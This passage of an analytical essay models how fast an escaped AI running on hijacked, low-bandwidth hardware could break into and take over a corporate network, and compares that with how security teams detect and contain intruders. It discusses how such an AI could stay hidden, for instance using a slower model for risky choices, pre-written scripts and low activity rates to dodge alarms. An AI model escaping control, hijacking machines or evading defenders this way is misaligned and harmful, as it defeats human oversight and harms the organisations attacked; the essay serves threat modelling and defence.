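Processing many requests at once helps networked machines more, because each would otherwise sit idle while a token travels through the others. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running a 30-billion-parameter model on three machines in California, New Jersey and Canada. With 32 simultaneous requests, the system produced 108 tokens per second in total, or 3.4 per request. If the twenty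 machines in the example could sustain 100 lines of thought at one token per second each, their total output would match that of one copy at native speed, though each line would still run at s = 100.

How much running extra copies of the AI helps depends on how well the work divides. Suppose a task needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning and each copy generates one token per second. One copy would take 28 hours. If the work splits into twenty equal, independent parts, twenty copies would finish it in 83 minutes. But if 10,000 of the tokens have to be generated one after another, twenty copies would take about four hours, and adding more could not reduce the time below 2.8 hours.

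Copies of an AI can easily share the work of reading a large collection of documents or comparing many possible plans. They can't easily share the work of finding the cause of an error when each test depends on the result of the last one. Extra copies also do little to help an AI answer a question in conversation or react to an administrator who has just logged in. The ERA essay's formula divides the total labour by the number of copies, which assumes that all the work can be split. In the formula for T, thinking time should count only the longest chain of steps that depend on one another.

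### A smaller, faster model or a larger, slower one

An AI short of hardware might do better with a smaller model. Generating each token with an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 4 GB from memory, so an ordinary computer with 80 GB/s of memory bandwidth could run it at up to 20 tokens per second, five times as fast as the model in the examples. The smaller model may be only moderately less capable. According to *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several performance measures.

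But an escaped model cannot simply become a smaller one. It can compress its weights further, but Javat and Kazakov warn that compressing a large model to two or three bits per parameter makes it less capable. It can also hand work to a different model, which may not share its aims.

Whether a smaller model is worth using depends on the consequences of mistakes. Suppose a task has ten steps. The large model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and the small one is right only 50 percent of the time but works five times as fast. These success rates are invented. If a mistake only wastes time, the small model needs two attempts per step on average and still finishes in well under half the time the large model takes. If any mistake could alert defenders, the large model has a 35 percent chance of completing all ten steps without one, while the small model has about a 0.1 percent chance.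 An AI trying to stay hidden would therefore have reason to use the slow model for risky decisions and the fast one for routine work.

### How quickly the slowdown shrinks

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold a year on a mathematics competition to as much as 1,000-fold.

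If the whole 13-fold fall came from models that read fewer bytes per token, an ordinary computer would go from s = 25 to about s = 2 in a year for the same level of ability. But part of the fall has other causes. A provider can also charge less per token by accepting a lower profit, or by serving more customers on each chip, which doesn't speed up any single line of thought. Neither would help an AI running on a few weak machines.

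New chips would help a rogue AI only if it could get them. By Patel and Singh's figures, the bandwidth of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips rose about fourfold between the 2020 and 2024 generations, or roughly 1.4-fold a year. These chips also raise the normal speed, so an AI left on old machines falls further below it. Network delay does not fall with the price of computing, although a smaller model would need fewer machines and therefore fewer network hops.

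The lag that Epoch AI found for consumer graphics cards is a more direct guide than cost. If that lag persists, abilities that need a data centre today will be available on a single card in about a year, at close to native speed, but only in new models with fewer parameters. A frontier model that escapes today would stay the same size, so it would keep most of its slowdown unless it found better hardware or passed its work to one of those newer models.

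## How long an intrusion takes when the thinking is slow

The slowdown factor gives the cost of each hour of thinking, but the number of hours depends on the intrusion. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, the 2023 ERA essay, calculates

calendar time = W ÷ (N × V × F),

where W is the hours of skilled human work, N the number of copies, V their speed relative to a person and F the share of their effort that goes into the attack. A slowdown reduces V, so the essay's V = 5 becomes 0.05 at s = 100.

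### Where the 10,000 hours come from

The essay sets W at 10,000 hours, as a lower bound for attacks on targets such as government departments. It bases this number partly on the SolarWinds campaign. Technology executives told a Senate hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part, but they had a reason to exaggerate, because hackers had breached their companies. The essay therefore assumes that 200 people worked 40-hour weeks for eight weeks of the 14-month campaign, or 64,000 hours in total. With 1,000 people, the total would be 320,000 hours.

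The other estimate starts from the servers that large hacking groups use to disguise their traffic. One group had about 1,000. The author's "intuition" is that building such a network takes months to years, and so at least 10,000 hours.

W is therefore a guess about the largest kind of operation, and many intrusions need far less work. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a method for scoring hacking scenarios, a full offensive operation can take one expert weeks or months. Four weeks of full-time work would be 160 hours, and six months would be about 1,000.

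The essay's table of examples also contains an error, in its first row:

| N | V | F | Time in the essay | Time by its formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 hours | 10,000 hours (14 months) |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours (83 days) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) |

In the first row, N × V × F equals 1, so the ten copies together attack no faster than one person. The printed 100 hours would be right if the AI spent all its effort on the attack (F = 1). The correction moves this example from four days to well outside the essay's feasible range of 1 to 100 days.

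The essay sets F = 1 for an escaped model, which is too high for an AI on hijacked machines because it also has to keep those machines running and stay hidden. If this took a quarter of its effort, F would be 0.75 and every attack would take a third longer.

### Work that copies cannot share, and work that is not thinking

The essay's estimate of 20 hours for a hundred escaped copies, each working five times as fast as a person, assumes they can divide all the work among themselves. If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, that tenth alone takes 200 hours, and the whole operation takes 218 hours, or nine days. At s = 100, the operation takes two and a half years instead of the formula's 83 days.

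Agents' work does seem to be largely sequential. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The agents called the model about once for every tool use, such as searching files or running a test. Later actions often depended on the exact output of earlier ones, which left few chances to work in parallel. Exploring an unfamiliar network is probably similar, because an intruder cannot examine a server before finding it.

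*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt at a task with ten shorter, independent attempts that split the same number of tokens. The ten counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. On medical questions, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 50 to 78 percent. On TerminalBench, a set of computing tasks in which each action changes the state of a machine, it raised the rate only from 66 to 72 percent, and the single long attempt did better when the total was below about five million tokens. Ten copies could still save time on such tasks if each had enough tokens to make progress, but on a real network they would also leave more traces than a single attempt.

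The essay's formula also treats all work as thinking, whereas T = fixed time + s × thinking time counts the two separately. Suppose an intruder has to work out how a network is organised, which takes three hours of thinking and one hour of fixed time. At s = 100, this job takes 301 hours instead of four, or 75 times as long. Suppose the intruder then copies a large archive over a slow connection, which takes six minutes of thinking and 96 hours of fixed time. At s = 100, the copying takes 106 hours instead of 96, which is only 10 percent longer. Thinking takes up more than half of the total time once s is larger than fixed time divided by thinking time. That ratio is one third for working out the network and 960 for the copying.

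For real agents the ratio is low. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' use of two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. Excluding time spent waiting for a person, the model's work took 41 percent of the time and tools took 59 percent. At that split, an agent at s = 5 would take 2.6 times as long as at native speed, and one at s = 100 would take 42 times as long. The split varies widely between steps. In a typical step the model worked for about five seconds and the tools for a tenth of a second. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of calls but 85 percent of all tool time.

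The formula can overestimate T because it assumes that the AI does nothing while it waits. During the 96 hours of copying, an AI at s = 100 could do almost an hour's worth of native-speed thinking about its next step. The formula can also underestimate T. A login session may expire, or an administrator may change a password, while the AI is still deciding how to use its access, and the AI then has to repeat part of the work.

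### The AI Security Institute's simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with roughly 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network, so the test covers the part of an intrusion that counts toward dwell time.

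AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten runs by the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing three of the ten runs, and it averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed three of ten runs on a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Epoch AI explains that the early version was an internal checkpoint, a snapshot from before the model's release, and that the much stronger newer version went to the organisations in Anthropic's security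 programme.

Those models are closed, so a copy could run on improvised hardware only if it escaped or somebody stole it. Models that anyone can download did worse. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get that far.

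McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on this network were still making progress as they approached 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. A slow AI can therefore make up for its speed by running for longer, but only if it is capable enough to keep making progress.

All these results overstate what the models could do to a company with working defences. The network had no active defenders and no defensive software, and the models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. An AI that had to avoid alarms would presumably have to think more at each step, and might have to give up some routes.

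### Turning tokens into days

*Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, points out that AISI published no timings. The token budget allows an estimate. A model writing 100 million tokens in a single stream would need 12 days at 100 tokens per second, 231 days at five, and more than three years at one.

But the budget counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and agents read far more than they write. At every step, the agent's software sends the model the whole history of the task so far, and all of it counts again. In a typical step of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model read about 119,000 tokens of old text and 875 of new text, and wrote only 214. Liu and colleagues found much the same on a far larger scale, with 68,000 tokens read for every 247 written, not counting hidden reasoning.

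The old text takes little time to process, because the computer has stored the intermediate results from processing it earlier in a cache. Across all of Zhu and colleagues' sessions, cached text made up 95.4 percent of tokens, new text 4.2 percent, and text the model wrote 0.34 percent. At those proportions, 100 million tokens would include 340,000 written tokens, which take less than an hour to produce at native speed.

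AISI's costs suggest that breaking into a network takes a similar mix of tokens to programming. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for this model, the programming mix would cost $83, whereas writing all 100 million tokens would cost $2,500. Even if all the other tokens were cached text, $85 would pay for at most 1.4 million written tokens.

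The table applies the programming mix to a full run. It assumes that a model reads new text 30 times as fast as it writes, since the weak machines for which both speeds are known read about 20 to 60 times as fast. Reading slows along with writing, so both count as thinking time. The three hours for tools assume about 17 seconds, the average in Zhu and colleagues' data, for each of some 650 steps.

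| Writing speed | s | If the model wrote all 100 million tokens | Writing | Reading new text | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens/s | 1 | 12 days | 0.9 hours | 0.4 hours | 3 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 20 tokens/s | 5 | 58 days | 4.7 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 9.7 hours |
| 5 tokens/s | 20 | 231 days | 19 hours | 8 hours | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 token/s | 100 | 3.2 years | 94 hours | 39 hours | 3 hours | 5.7 days |

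At s = 100, the run takes only 31 times as long as at native speed because the tools do not slow down. If the model wrote as much as the price allows, the run would take about 17 days. The native-speed estimate is less certain. On TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues equate a time limit of 3.3 hours with about 7.3 million tokens, and at that pace 100 million tokens would take 45 hours. Since the price rules out much more writing, most of the time beyond the native-speed estimate would have to come from tools and provider delays, which need not grow with s.

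The assumption that the AI can keep a cache is the weakest part of the calculation for poor hardware. The cache takes up memory, which is scarce on such hardware. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the earlier text at every step, which would add 37 days at s = 100 unless the AI worked with a much shorter history.

The number of tokens also varies from run to run. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many as another. The expensive runs were no more likely to succeed than those of moderate cost. They often went back to the same files repeatedly, which would add days to a slow AI's work.

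Failed runs also add to the time. If each attempt takes 5.7 days and three in ten succeed, an AI that starts again after each failure needs 19 days on average. If six in ten succeed, it needs nine or ten days. On a real network, it might continue from where it got stuck, or a failed attempt might get it detected.

These figures can replace the essay's guess at V. A model that does 20 hours of expert work in 4.4 hours has V = 4.5, close to the essay's 5. At s = 100, V is about 0.15, three times what it would be if all the work slowed down 100-fold. The next table extends the estimate to larger operations, assuming a single copy that succeeds on the first attempt and takes time in proportion to the expert's hours.

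| Operation | Expert hours | Native speed | s = 20 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated network | 20 | 4.4 hours | 30 hours | 5.7 days |
| One expert for four weeks | 160 | 1.5 days | 10 days | 46 days |
| One expert for six months | 1,000 | 9 days | 62 days | 9 months |
| The ERA essay's lower bound | 10,000 | 3 months | 1.7 years | 7.8 years |

The size of the operation matters more than any plausible slowdown. A single copy at s = 100 could take over a small, undefended network in about six days, which is how long a typical intruder who doesn't use ransomware goes unnoticed in Sophos's cases. It could not carry out an operation like SolarWinds unless it did most of the preparation elsewhere.

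However, the time a task takes an expert is only a rough guide to how many tokens an AI needs for it. On AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved all six that take experts more than eight hours, using at most 2.5 million tokens for each. Per expert hour, that is at most a sixteenth of the token budget for the simulated network. Long operations might therefore go faster than the table suggests where the work resembles these tasks, and slower where the AI has to keep track of a large network.

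### Programs written in advance

Once an AI has written a program, the program runs at the same speed however slowly the model generates tokens, because the processor executes it without the model. A script of 2,500 tokens, or about 200 lines, takes 25 seconds to write at native speed and 42 minutes at s = 100. The AI can then run it as often as it needs to, on as many machines as it controls.

Simple programs can be far faster than any language model. MalwareTech gives the example of SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm that copied itself between computers. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every vulnerable system. A model running at one token per second would write about six words in 8.5 seconds and less than a page in ten minutes.

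MalwareTech argues that the routes from a first foothold to control of a whole network differ so little that a simple script could follow most of them, and that criminals still do the work by hand because they already succeed often enough. If MalwareTech is right, a slow AI could write such a script before it breaks in and would then need much less than 5.7 days inside. MalwareTech cites the security company CrowdStrike for an average breakout time of 29 minutes among criminals in 2025. A model at s = 100 can write two and a half pages in 29 minutes, so it could match the criminals only with a script prepared beforehand.

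The claim rests on one practitioner's experience, though, and the AISI results count somewhat against it. AISI deliberately made its network vulnerable, but most of the models still got stuck partway. A script handles only the situations its author foresaw. The WannaCry worm, for example, is still spreading years after its kill switch stopped the ransomware from locking files.

The AI still has to think when a result is ambiguous or unexpected. It may have to find out why a tool failed, judge which of thousands of files are worth taking, answer a suspicious employee's email or decide whether a closed account means somebody has noticed the intrusion. Even in ordinary programming, Liu and colleagues found that tools failed in 9 percent of the tasks users gave their agents, and that retries could quadruple the computing a task needed.

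Suppose a script carries out 50 actions in an hour, and five of them produce results it cannot interpret. If the model needs 3,000 tokens to resolve each one, the interruptions add two and a half minutes at native speed and a little over four hours at s = 100. If one of the five is a sign that an administrator is investigating, the slow AI needs 50 minutes to work that out.

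## Automated and human detection compared

A slow AI that takes 50 minutes to recognise an investigation is in danger only if somebody has started one. Security software flags far more activity than people have time to examine, and an alert has to pass through several stages before anyone cuts the intruder off. Software completes some of these stages in seconds, but others wait hours or days for a person to act.

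### From an alert to containment

Suppose an intruder tries to copy the passwords stored on an office computer at two in the morning. Endpoint detection software records the attempt and compares it with rules that describe known kinds of malicious behaviour. Other software needs no description of the attack because it gives each event an anomaly score, which measures how far the event departs from what that computer or account normally does. Either method can raise an alert within seconds.

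The alert then joins the queue for triage. The analyst who opens it must find out whether the attempt was real, which accounts it exposed and whether the intruder has reached other machines. Somebody then has to decide whether the danger justifies taking a server offline or locking a manager's account. The organisation isolates the computer and changes the passwords only after that decision. MalwareTech (Marcus Hutchins) notes that the security operations centre often does not control these last steps. Other departments join the discussion, and the whole sequence can take days.

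Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey of security teams, reports that investigating an alert takes roughly 75 minutes on average. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) describes a typical security operations centre as having ten full-time staff. If all ten spent a full 40-hour week investigating, they would get through 320 alerts, or about 46 a day. An alert behind 300 others would wait almost a week.

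TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey in which most security teams missed more than half of their alerts. The company that paid for the survey sells an AI platform for security teams, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

Teams usually move faster once they have confirmed a threat. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, Lemon (2025) asked organisations how long they typically take from detecting a confirmed threat to scoping or containing it. Three percent answered seconds, 40 percent minutes, 38 percent hours and 8 percent within a day. Five percent needed several days, and the rest did not know.

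Those answers look optimistic next to other figures. ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) gives an average of 16 hours for containment without automation, and IBM's survey of data breaches gives a mean of 64 days. Lemon's respondents estimated their usual performance on threats they had already confirmed, so their answers may leave out the time an alert spent in the queue. IBM's sample includes only organisations that suffered a breach, so it leaves out most cases in which a company isolated the computer quickly enough to prevent one.

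Containment at 2:01 is technically possible. According to MalwareTech, nearly every endpoint detection product can quarantine a computer automatically. But only 13 percent of Lemon's respondents had fully automated their response, down from 16 percent a year earlier, and the share responding within seconds fell from 8 to 3 percent. Lemon suggests that organisations fear false alarms and disruption to their business.

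### Who notices first

In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the organisation noticed first in 52 percent of cases. An outsider, such as the police or a security company, noticed first in 34 percent, and the attacker revealed the intrusion in the other 14 percent. A year earlier, organisations and outsiders had each noticed first in 43 percent of cases.

Ransomware crews distort these shares because they so often announce themselves. Without the ransomware cases, the organisation was first to notice the intrusion about 54 percent of the time, an outsider 37 percent, and the attacker revealed it just under 10 percent of the time. If the remaining intruders who announced themselves would otherwise have been discovered in the same proportions as the rest, the organisation would notice a quiet intruder first about 59 percent of the time, and an outsider 41 percent.

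Outsiders discover a significant share of intrusions. They do not depend on the victim's own alarms, since an investigator may find a company's stolen files on someone else's server. Mandiant's dwell times show that outsiders also tend to discover intrusions later than victims do.

Mandiant's 52 percent for internal finds includes alerts, employees' reports and deliberate searches, so it is less clear how many were automatic. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked 444 security staff what triggers a response from their team. The most common triggers were endpoint alerts, at 86 percent, and automated alerts from a SIEM, a system that collects logs from across a network, at 78 percent. Users' reports were at 77 percent and threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders that nobody has reported, was at 63 percent.

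Respondents could choose several answers, so these percentages count the teams that ever use a source, not the intrusions each source finds. A team that receives a thousand endpoint alerts and one phone call from an employee would select both. In an older survey, *SANS SOC Survey*, Crowley (2023) found that more than 75 percent of respondents had detected incidents before an outsider told them, with 9 percent doing so through hunting. So most internal discoveries probably begin with an alert or an employee who notices something odd.

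### Strengths of software and people

Automated detection runs at night, when many criminals work. Sophos (2026) found that attackers launched 88 percent of ransomware, and carried out 79 percent of data theft, outside business hours. About a fifth of the security operations centres in Crowley's 2025 survey did not run around the clock. At those centres, an intruder who finishes overnight may do so while no analyst is on duty. The simulated takeover that would take an AI 5.7 days at s = 100 would include at least three working days, even if it ran over a weekend, so analysts would be on duty for part of it.

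But software can only analyze what it records. People can notice an intrusion by its effects, even on systems with no security software. For example, an employee sees a password reset that nobody requested, an accountant questions a bill, or a customer asks about a strange email.

False alarms limit the benefit of the software's speed. Suppose a network records a million events a day and the detection software wrongly flags one in 10,000, producing 100 false alarms. If an intruder sets off one real alarm that day and the ten-person team opens 46 of the 101 alarms at random, it has about a 45 percent chance of opening the real one. If the team makes the software more sensitive and gets 300 false alarms a day, but still opens 46, the chance falls to about 15 percent. The numbers are invented and real triage is not random, but the example shows how adding alarms can make detection worse. MalwareTech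 describes companies that switch on every available alert and overwhelm their analysts. Lemon likewise found that false positives were the leading burden on security teams.

Rules are worse than anomaly scores at catching novel attacks. Crowley wrote in 2025 that teams design alerts to catch known threats, and that skilled intruders can avoid triggering them. Threat hunting is meant to find the intruders that alerts miss, but 48 percent of teams that year relied on partly automated hunting with vendors' tools, which Crowley considers closer to searching old records than to real hunting. Kutscher recommends software that looks for departures from normal behaviour, such as unusual bulk operations.

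An AI intruder may be less novel than it sounds. MalwareTech argues that AI automates techniques defenders have already documented. Even an AI that gets in through an unknown flaw has to act inside the network, on machines the defenders control.

### AI as a triage analyst

Language models could shorten the queue of alerts if they investigated as reliably as people. In Prophet Security's survey, 72 percent of the teams using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. The average reduction was about a third, which would shorten a 75-minute investigation to 50 minutes. The ten-person team could then open 68 alerts a day instead of 46, and its chance of opening the real alarm among 101 alerts would rise from 45 to 68 percent.

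However, the teams estimated these savings themselves, and they reflect only speed. If the AI wrongly dismissed a third of real intrusions, the 68 percent would fall back to 45. A better test would give analysts with and without AI the same alerts, including some from known intrusions, and measure both how long they took and how many intrusions they missed.

Practitioners are lukewarm about AI detection tools. In Lemon's survey, 16 percent rated AI and machine-learning tools extremely effective at detecting threats, compared with 43 percent for endpoint detection software. Thirteen percent rated the AI tools ineffective, compared with 3 percent for endpoint software. The ratings date from 2025 and cover older machine-learning tools as well as language models.

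How teams use AI may explain some of the disappointment. By 2026, 79 percent of Crowley's respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36 percent had made it part of a defined workflow. The others mostly used it individually, with no consistent way to check its answers. Crowley worries most about analysts who trust a confident, well-written answer and lack the skill to challenge it.

### Fast intruders and slow containment

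Short breakout times explain why security companies are so concerned with speed. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to break out in 2025, down from about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began taking data within four minutes of getting in. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports that ReliaQuest found a similar average of 34 minutes among its own customers.

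Criminals have also sped up the handover from the group that breaks in to the group that carries out the attack. Mandiant's median handover time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A minor alert about a fake browser update can therefore be the only warning before a serious attack. Mandiant advises teams to treat such alerts as urgent, though this adds to a queue of urgent alerts that is already too long.

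In a September 2026 essay, MalwareTech disputes the usual conclusion that defenders need AI to keep up. With an average breakout time of 29 minutes, the whole organisation has 29 minutes to get from the first alert to containment, and reading the alert is only part of that. If the steps after triage take 30 minutes, the average criminal gets beyond the first machine even when an AI triages the alert instantly.

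In his account, the most common failure comes after the software has raised an alert. The organisation reacts too late or incompletely, for instance by wiping the infected computer but leaving the stolen password active.

His remedies are old and don't require AI. Some alerts, including those for password theft, are so rarely wrong that he thinks they should automatically isolate the computer and lock the account. A company can reconnect a computer it isolated by mistake, but it can't undo a ransomware attack. Better still, it can store passwords where an intruder can't reach them, give each account only the access it needs, and stop office computers from connecting directly to one another.

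He also doubts that AI is responsible for the faster attacks. Breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and he sees few criminals using AI agents. He thinks defence is harder for an AI than attack. An attacking AI can usually tell at once whether a step worked, while a defending one has to sift through far more data, avoid shutting down legitimate business and work out whether the intruder has gone.

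The companies selling AI-run defence disagree. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers calls the situation an "AI arms race" that security teams can win only by being faster than their attackers. IBM's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) ranks AI and automation among the most effective ways to limit the damage from a breach. ReliaQuest claims that defenders using AI agents contain threats in four minutes on average, compared with 16 hours by hand.

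The four-minute figure includes containment, so if it is right, it is evidence against MalwareTech's objection that AI products speed up triage but leave containment slow. But the comparison is with having no automation, so part of the gain may come from simple automatic quarantine, which MalwareTech also recommends. The agents may also have handled easier cases or worked for better-organised customers. To separate these explanations, ReliaQuest would have to compare AI agents with ordinary automatic rules on the same alerts.

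Defensive AI might also help prevent intrusions. An essay on Schneier on Security describes how AI systems could find and repair flaws in an organisation's software before attackers can use them, leading eventually to a "self-healing network", though it labels this speculation. Like MalwareTech, the essay favours removing weaknesses over trying to outpace an intruder who is already inside.

The evidence so far better supports MalwareTech's view of which steps take the most time. Software already raises alerts in seconds, while Lemon's respondents most often need minutes or hours to contain a threat. But MalwareTech's claim that most failures come after a correct alert is based on his own experience, and the large number of unopened alerts suggests that triage is also a serious bottleneck.

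### The time a slow AI gives back

Defenders have much more time when the intruder is slow. Suppose an AI at native speed could match the criminals' 29-minute breakout time and spent 41 percent of it thinking, as the programming agents described earlier did. It would spend about 12 minutes thinking and 17 minutes waiting for tools. The table shows how the breakout time grows as the thinking slows down.

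| Slowdown factor | Breakout time | Time left after a 75-minute investigation | Time left after 16 hours of manual containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 29 minutes | None | None |
| s = 5 | 77 minutes | 2 minutes | None |
| s = 20 | 4.2 hours | 3 hours | None |
| s = 100 | 20 hours | 19 hours | 4 hours |

At s = 100, even an organisation that does everything by hand could isolate the first machine before the AI left it, if the alert came at the start and somebody opened it promptly. Later steps would also take longer. Sophos found that human attackers typically need 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions on many corporate networks. If thinking took up the same share of that time, an AI at s = 100 would need almost six days. In Lemon's survey, 89 percent of respondents said they typically contain a confirmed threat within a day.

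These comparisons don't hold if the AI prepares a script before it breaks in. The 27-second breakout and the 22-second handover show how quickly prepared steps can run.

The extra time also doesn't help defenders if nobody opens the alert. An organisation that ignores more than half its alerts may ignore the same one for six days as easily as for 29 minutes. Incomplete containment is also dangerous at any speed. SANS (2026) reports that 68 percent of organisations detect attacks on accounts and passwords within 24 hours, but only 55 percent contain them in that time. About one in five of those that detect an attack within a day therefore leave the intruder with some access after that day. A fast intruder can do much more with an extra day than a slow AI can, but both can keep using a password that nobody has cancelled.

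### What sets off detection

Whether slowness helps or hurts an intruder overall depends on what triggers its discovery. Some triggers come with the passage of time, such as an account audit, a monthly bill, an analyst's scheduled hunt or a tip from an outsider. The longer the AI is present, the more of these events it has to get through undetected.

Other discoveries depend on individual actions. Software may check every login and every program that starts, whether they come a second or a day apart. The clearest example is a honeypot, a decoy system with no real purpose, which defenders set up so that any interaction with it becomes evidence (Hammouchi and Lenzini, *InferD*, 2026). An AI that contacts a honeypot gives itself away whether it runs slowly or fast.

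Some alarms go off when activity exceeds a certain rate, such as hundreds of failed logins in a minute or an unusually large data transfer. Slow thinking can lower an AI's average rate of activity, which makes it less likely to trigger these alarms.

In the simulated corporate network, a takeover involved about 650 actions and took an estimated 4.4 hours at native speed or 5.7 days at s = 100. The checks in the table are invented, and their timing is unrelated to the AI's arrival.

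| Trigger | Native speed | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily review of logs | 18% chance that one takes place during the attack | Five or six reviews |
| Weekly hunt for intruders | 3% chance | 81% chance |
| Monthly bill or audit | 0.6% chance | 19% chance |
| Check on every action | 650 checks | 650 checks |
| Alarm based on average activity | 148 actions an hour | 5 actions an hour |

These are the chances of facing a review, and a review may miss the intruder. The average rate is also misleading, because a slow AI may think for an hour and then run a script that performs fifty actions in a minute, or copy a large archive as fast as the network allows. Alarms based on rate would respond to those bursts much as they would to a fast intruder's.

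A slower AI may also need to take more actions, because it has to log in again whenever a session expires while it is thinking. If it runs on a hijacked machine, the owner has longer to notice the noise, the electricity bill or how poorly everything else runs.

Software does most of the checking of individual actions and rates, while people carry out most audits and hunts and provide most outside tips. A slowdown therefore shifts an intruder's relative exposure from automatic alarms to people. The two still work together, since a single action can raise an alert on Monday and, at s = 100, the AI may still be at work when an analyst reaches that alert on Thursday.

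This also means that a slowdown does not multiply the dwell time by s. If detection depended only on elapsed time, the dwell time would stay the same and the AI would complete less of its task. If detection depended only on the AI's actions, the AI would get equally far before discovery, but over more days. It would get further only to the extent that detection depended on a high rate of activity.

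### Gaps in what defenders can see

All three kinds of trigger require somebody or something to be watching. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 24 percent of security leaders said the biggest barrier to using their operations centre fully was a lack of visibility across the organisation, the most common answer. Only 45 percent of security teams fully or partly monitored equipment such as industrial controllers, building systems and smart sensors. Chapman describes one case where attackers launched ransomware from an unpatched webcam, and another where attackers touched just one monitored computer during a three-hour attack.

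Where endpoint detection software cannot run, defenders watch the traffic around the device. Chapman recommends looking for connections from network addresses where no monitoring software is installed, which can reveal a machine nobody knew about. Mandiant advises organisations to check whether important systems actually send the records they are assumed to send, and to remove equipment they no longer use.

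Valid accounts create a second blind spot, because the use of a stolen login can look like ordinary work. Maxim Deweerdt, an incident responder quoted in Crowley's survey, says that most teams he works with have built proper coverage of their computers but only assume that they cover their accounts. The problem is growing as organisations add non-human accounts, such as those that let one program log in to another. SANS reports that 75 percent of organisations have more of these accounts than before. A company's own AI agent would typically use one. Defenders limit the risk by giving each account as little access as possible and by checking its behaviour throughout a session as well as at login.

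Short log retention matters especially with a slow intruder. The operation estimated earlier for s = 100 lasts nine months. If an investigator discovered it only at the end, 90-day logs would not cover the first six months. The investigator might then remove the AI from the machines it used recently and miss an older foothold. Mandiant recommends keeping logs for much longer and copying them immediately to a central store, so that an intruder who wipes a machine's own records does not destroy the only copy. It also recommends an alarm for any system that unexpectedly stops sending logs.

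## Calculating the chance of finishing unnoticed

As an invented example, suppose a task has three days of fixed time, mostly running scripts and moving data, and one day of thinking at native speed. A slowdown by a factor of s lengthens only the thinking, so the task takes T = 3 + s days. It takes four days at native speed, 13 at s = 10, 103 at s = 100 and 1,003 at s = 1,000. If a model at native speed works about 4.5 times as fast as a human expert, as estimated earlier, the task would take one expert roughly eleven weeks.

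### The odds at each speed

The simplest assumption is that the chance of detection stays the same every day. Hidden intruders then dwindle like a radioactive substance, with the median dwell time m as their half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same mathematics to describe how AI agents fail at long tasks. Half of the intruders remain after one median, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, so

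chance of being unnoticed at the end = 2^(−T/m).

For s = 10 and a median of 14 days, T is 13 days. Dividing 13 by 14 gives 0.93, and 2^(−0.93) is 0.53, so the chance of finishing unnoticed is 53 percent.

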